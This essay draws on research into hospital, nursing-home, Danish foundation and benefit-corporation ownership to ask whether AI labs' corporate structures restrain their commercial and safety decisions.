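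A simple before-and-after comparison suggested that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised deaths during the stay and the following 90 days by about 2%. But the homes had also begun to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. Patients tend to choose the nearest home, so Gupta and colleagues used distance to identify people who went to a private equity home largely because they lived near one. They estimated with this method that deaths rose by 11%. Nursing assistants' hours per patient fell by 3%, and interest payments more than tripled.

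Both the old and the new owners of these homes wanted profits, but they differed in how strongly and how soon they wanted them. This suggests that comparisons of AI labs should consider investors' deadlines and debts as well as whether a company is a nonprofit.

### What happens when a hospital converts?

In late 2010 a for-profit company, Vanguard, bought the Detroit Medical Center, the largest provider of charity care in Michigan. According to The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*, local people worried that the center would stop treating the uninsured.

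Karen Joynt and colleagues studied 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010, and 631 similar hospitals that did not. They compared the two years before each conversion with the two years after it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn't mean lower quality, study finds*. Profit margins improved more at the converting hospitals, but HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014) reports no effect on mortality or on measures of treatment quality. The proportion of poor and minority patients did not change either. Ashish Jha, the senior author, called the focus on ownership "a distraction" in the Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014).

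Earlier hospital conversions look worse. Some research found that mortality rose for one or two years after a hospital became for-profit, while profits rose and staffing fell. Sloan's *Hospital Ownership Conversions* (2002) reviewed this research and added national data on discharged patients, finding no effect on deaths in hospital but more pneumonia complications. Costs may have changed more than care. According to California Healthline's *For-Profit Hospitals*, Medicare spending per person rose by $1,295 between 1989 and 1995 in 33 areas where every hospital converted, and by $866 in the comparison areas.

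Conversions have the same weakness as OpenAI's restructurings, because buyers choose their targets. In *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, Dafny and Dranove (2006) studied a 1988 rule change that let hospitals raise their operating margins by at least five points simply by upcoding. Hospitals that had left most of this money unclaimed were more likely to get new, for-profit managers. Restraint can therefore attract buyers who will end it, unless someone can refuse to sell. Some of the 37-point rise at converted hospitals may have happened because buyers picked hospitals that had been holding back.

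### How competition changed the nonprofits

Nonprofit hospitals behaved differently when they competed with for-profit ones. In markets with many for-profit hospitals, Silverman and Skinner found some evidence that nonprofits were almost as likely to upcode as their rivals. Duggan returned to the Californian programme in *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (2000) and found that nonprofits with for-profit competitors nearby responded more strongly to the new payments than other nonprofits did. Their governing boards also had a different composition, which suggests that competition may eventually influence who sits on a board as well as what the board decides.

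Horwitz and Nichols (2007), in *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, found the same pattern in medical services. Nonprofits in markets with many for-profits offered more of the profitable services and fewer of the unprofitable ones. In their explanation, the nonprofit's goal stays the same. It wants to treat as many people as it can, and it uses the profit from some patients to pay for others. If a for-profit rival attracts the profitable patients, the nonprofit can no longer afford its old mix of services and has to look for money elsewhere. Duggan thinks that competition itself is responsible, and his results do not support an explanation based on hospitals' finances.

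Either account would fit Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral pause pledge. But if Horwitz and Nichols are right, a mission-controlled lab could become less restrained without any change in its directors' values, and might recover some of that restraint if it became richer.

Competition doesn't always make care worse. Gupta and colleagues cite research in which private equity owners of nursing homes increased nursing staff in competitive markets and reduced it in concentrated ones. Families can count nurses on a visit, so a home may win customers by hiring more. Honest diagnosis coding would probably not win a hospital customers in the same way, because families can't check the codes and would have little reason to reward honesty.

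Law enforcement can change a firm's conduct without a change of owner. Upcoding fell after 1996, following lawsuits and bad publicity. *Detecting Medicare Abuse* (Becker, Kessler and McClellan, 2004) examined a 20% sample of older Medicare patients hospitalized between 1994 and 1998 with any of six illnesses prone to abusive billing. It found that stronger anti-fraud enforcement lowered the bills of some kinds of hospitals and patients without harming patients' health.

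### Foundations and benefit corporations

Denmark has the nearest large-scale equivalent of OpenAI's structure. Foundations control some of its biggest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned companies with companies that had other owners. The foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less, survived longer, and scored higher on an index of long-term thinking in finance, investment and employment. In Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*, Thomsen says foundation-owned companies live five times as long as others.

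*Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (Børsting and Thomsen, 2017) found that foundation-owned companies had better reputations, paid their employees more and kept them longer.

These results call for caution. A founder is more likely to leave a healthy company to a foundation than a failing one. The foundations' charters require them to keep the company alive, so its survival partly reflects whether the foundation followed its charter. Nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, also helped fund the research. The original article did not mention this funding, which a *Corrigendum* (2019) later disclosed.

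The Danish evidence supports the claim that a foundation can protect a purpose for decades. It is much weaker evidence that a foundation protects outsiders. A foundation-owned brewery can plan for the next century and still sell a product that harms some of its drinkers. A habit of keeping managers could even be a disadvantage at an AI lab, where the board's main power is to replace the chief executive.

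Research on benefit corporations has mostly covered their charters and investors, with little on how they treat the public. The best evidence of conduct comes from J. Haskell Murray's *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), which found that fewer than one in ten early benefit corporations had met their simple duty under state law to publish reports. Many were tiny businesses that may not have known the rule, so a large lab with lawyers should do better.

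*Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) summarises a study of listed public benefit corporations. More than half had either supervoting stock or a rule requiring a large majority vote to drop the public benefit status, but most of their other charter provisions were about as common at ordinary corporations and did nothing to strengthen the stated benefit. *Organizational Characteristics of US Benefit Corporations* (The Conference Board, 2020), based on a national count, concludes that benefit corporation laws serve some firms but have not transformed the pursuit of shareholder value, as their supporters promised they would.

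### How far does this carry over to AI labs?

The hospital most like OpenAI or Anthropic is probably a nonprofit surrounded by for-profit rivals, and differences in billing nearly disappeared where nonprofits had such rivals. This suggests that labs would differ only slightly in ordinary commercial decisions, such as pricing or the date of a routine release. But labs differ from hospitals and Danish companies in several ways, some of which suggest larger differences between labs and others smaller ones.

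*Does the profit motive make Jack nimble?* (2006) found that for-profit hospitals enter growing markets and leave shrinking ones more readily than nonprofit hospitals do. Legal form should matter less for AI labs, because they need far more capital than hospitals. A nonprofit hospital can expand slowly and keep treating local patients, but a lab that does so soon stops being a frontier lab, so a mission-controlled lab can't ignore its investors.

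Duggan found that nonprofits showed no extra restraint, even though their managers could not keep the profits. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic can profit through their shares, which also suggests that the labs' legal forms will do little to restrain them.

However, AI labs can harm people who are not their customers. A hospital mostly harms its patients or their insurers, who may notice and sue, but the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model. Customers have little reason to pay for that person's safety, so directors who care about it could make more difference than they would at a hospital. The evidence on billing, unprofitable services and nursing homes supports this, because ownership mattered most where buyers could not see the harm or would not pay to prevent it. But a lab's customers won't reward it for protecting outsiders, which makes that protection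 harder to sustain against a cheaper or faster rival.

The pressure that Dafny and Dranove found should also be weaker at OpenAI and Anthropic than at many nonprofit hospitals, as long as the Foundation and the trust keep their power over the boards.

The hospital studies measure averages over thousands or millions of routine cases, so they can't show how directors would behave in the rare decisions where a trust might matter most.
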